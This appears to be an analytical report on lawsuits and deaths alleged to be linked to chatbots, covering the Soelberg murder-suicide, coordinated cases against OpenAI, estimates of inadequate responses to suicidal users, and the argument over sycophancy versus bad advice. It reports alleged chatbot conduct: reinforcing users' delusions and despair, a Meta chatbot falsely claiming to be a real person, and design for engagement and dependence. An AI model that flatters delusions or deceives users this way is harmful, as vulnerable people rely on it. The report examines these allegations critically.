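Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's own estate has brought a federal suit. OpenAI argued that the federal court should dismiss it because of the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His ruling did not address what caused the deaths.

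Incident databases can present allegations as findings. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), an entry with an AI-written summary, states as fact that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and contributed to the killing, but the estates still have to prove this in court.

The California state cases against OpenAI are moving slowly. The judge who coordinated the first 12 paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raine suit. The plaintiffs are applying the law on defective products to software and argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families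 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Some of the other cases could end without a court deciding what caused a death. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A court could agree that the company misled parents without linking ChatGPT to a particular suicide. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A judge could accept that argument even if ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman.

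### How many cases are public

There is no official count of deaths linked to chatbots. Dupré reported in *Quadruple It* in late 2025 that people had publicly linked ChatGPT to at least eight deaths. By early March 2026, a memorial website called LLMDeathCount listed 23 deaths linked to any chatbot since March 2023, 16 of them to ChatGPT, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. The site is also a campaign, and it describes chatbots as having caused these deaths. The oldest victim listed was 83, the same age as Suzanne Adams, whom a chatbot user killed. If that entry is hers, the list is not limited to people who used chatbots themselves.

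The total is now higher. In October 2026, for example, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died that April, sued OpenAI. Their suit is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs are survivors, so not every suit represents a death. The number of suits has almost tripled since February, but many concern events from 2025, and families have since learned that they can sue. A North Carolina couple has also sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

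These numbers are tiny compared with the number of users, so coincidence is a serious possibility. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If they died by suicide at 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, there would be about 85,000 such deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The public cases usually involve more than ChatGPT use, since families have found long conversations about suicide or delusions. However, someone already planning suicide may be more likely to raise it with a chatbot, so the conversation could be a symptom of the crisis instead of a cause.

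The same figures are also consistent with many unrecorded cases. For a case to be recorded, a family has to find the conversations, suspect that they contributed to the death and be willing to say so in public. If chatbots had contributed to one in a hundred of those hypothetical deaths, there would be 850 such deaths a year, and most might never be reported in the news or brought to court.

Marcus's second forecast, that perhaps hundreds or thousands of similar incidents would follow, can't be judged right or wrong because he set no deadline and "incidents" could include breakdowns that nobody reported. The deaths that people have publicly linked to chatbots appear to number in the dozens, well short of what he thought possible.

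### Books, films and chatbots

In his article on the Belgian case, Marcus raised the objection that people blamed books and films for suicides long before chatbots existed, so the focus on chatbots may be unfair. He replied that every life matters, that chatbots operate on a very large scale, and that people develop an intimacy with them. He added that we don't abandon seatbelts just because some people die in cars anyway.

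One of his readers shared his concern but thought this reply missed the harder question of what a chatbot does to people that a novel does not. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after its publication in 1774, and the reader doubted that anyone yet had a good theory of how either novels or chatbots influence people.

The strongest part of Marcus's reply is his point about intimacy. A novel has the same words for every reader, but a chatbot adapts to what one person tells it and may keep doing so for months, so it can reinforce that person's particular fears. It can also respond to signs of danger by urging the person to get help, which a novel cannot do. His point about scale is weaker as evidence of cause, because more users also means more coincidences.

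### An estimate for American users

Mengesha and colleagues examined conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find out whether chatbots are becoming safer for people in distress. They estimated how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, and counted either as a harmful event whether or not the user later came to harm.

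The researchers began with ChatGPT's published user numbers, assumed that 18% of its users were American, and used its share of web traffic to estimate the total across all services. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every service in both years.

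To estimate the quality of the responses, they again relied on OpenAI's grading of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed that about 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
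| Inadequate responses | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share inadequate | 60% | 33% |

The number of inadequate responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half, so the class is Mitigating. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. This result modestly favours improvement, but it depends on error margins that the researchers describe as rough.

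Annual totals also obscure a sharp change during 2025. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 conversations a week, of which 60%, or about 31,000, would have had an inadequate response. In December 2025, the same calculation gives about 365,000 conversations, of which 8%, or about 29,000, would have had an inadequate response. The weekly number of inadequate responses was slightly lower even though use had grown sevenfold. The total for 2025 is high because use grew quickly for seven months before the better model arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a year.

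A constant error in the 0.15% figure would change the totals but not the rate. The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's grades, and OpenAI is a defendant with an interest in showing progress. It chose difficult conversations to grade, so ordinary ones may have gone better. It also published no grades for models before GPT-4o, although the estimate covers months when ChatGPT still used them.

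Other companies' chatbots may behave differently. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and its characters tend to agree with people. A separate estimate for teenagers could therefore show a different trend.

The estimate cannot be checked against the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests or general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about users in distress. A handful of reported cases is compatible with millions of inadequate responses, because most such responses probably do not lead to an injury.

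### People whom chatbots helped

By the same estimate, about 8 million conversations in 2025 received an adequate response. Some of the people in those conversations may have sought help they would not otherwise have found, but an adequate response alone does not show that the person got better.

Many people want this kind of support. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. PolitiFact reports that research shows people find chatbots an attractive and affordable alternative to counselling. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ms Ramos, call for urgent regulation but describe chatbots as excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress or mild problems.

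That is a clinical opinion, not a measured result. Their evidence of harm is also limited, since they drew it largely from news reports and call it "necessarily anecdotal". People whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to sue, so the public record will make chatbots look more dangerous than they are on balance, and nobody can yet estimate by how much.

### Bad advice or too much agreement

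Whether these deaths confirm the warning about overtrust depends on what went wrong. Marcus thought people were taking advice from an incompetent source. He believed that media coverage had made chatbots sound smarter and friendlier than they are, and that vulnerable patients should not have been talking to one that could not handle the situation.

Some cases fit that explanation well. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a cognitively impaired man who believed a Meta chatbot's false claim to be a real person and died after setting out to meet it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a family's allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter, who had epilepsy, alive. If the allegation is true, her death belongs with the physical injuries from bad medical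 advice.

Frances and Ramos instead argue that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, which leads the chatbots to validate whatever a user believes. Validation comforts most people, but it can be dangerous for someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts who needs to hear disagreement. The eight states likewise accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI had already found, in research quoted by PolitiFact, that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction".

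Excessive agreement is a different fault from factual error. A model could answer every question on AA-Omniscience correctly and still reinforce a user's despair. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, the harm may even have come from accurate information. That danger would have remained if Suleyman's and Altman's forecasts about hallucination had come true.

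When a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion that his neighbours are spying on him, it makes a false statement because it is agreeable, and he then relies on it. Better factual knowledge might not prevent this, because no database records whether a particular person's neighbours are spying. A Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a crisis has sued OpenAI over conduct of this kind, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

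Records of harm to children suggest that invented facts are the smaller part of the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* attributes 146 of its 1,331 incidents mainly to overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and 47 to hallucination. However, the larger category combines Marcus's explanation with that of Frances and Ramos, so it cannot show which is more common. The researchers also agreed only moderately on how to classify the failures, and they treat the results as associations, not causes. They put the 14-year-old's death in Florida in the larger category. A test that grades one answer at a time would miss the danger that, as they point out, months of conversation can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule.

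The record therefore partly supports the warning about overtrust. The warning describes the man who believed the Meta chatbot, and it would describe the epilepsy case and many of the delusion cases if the allegations are true. Most of the suicide cases, as the families describe them, instead involve a chatbot that was too agreeable with someone in despair. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* comes closest to anticipating both kinds of case, because Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that people would find meaning in a machine's words, and people can find meaning in sympathy as well as in false claims.
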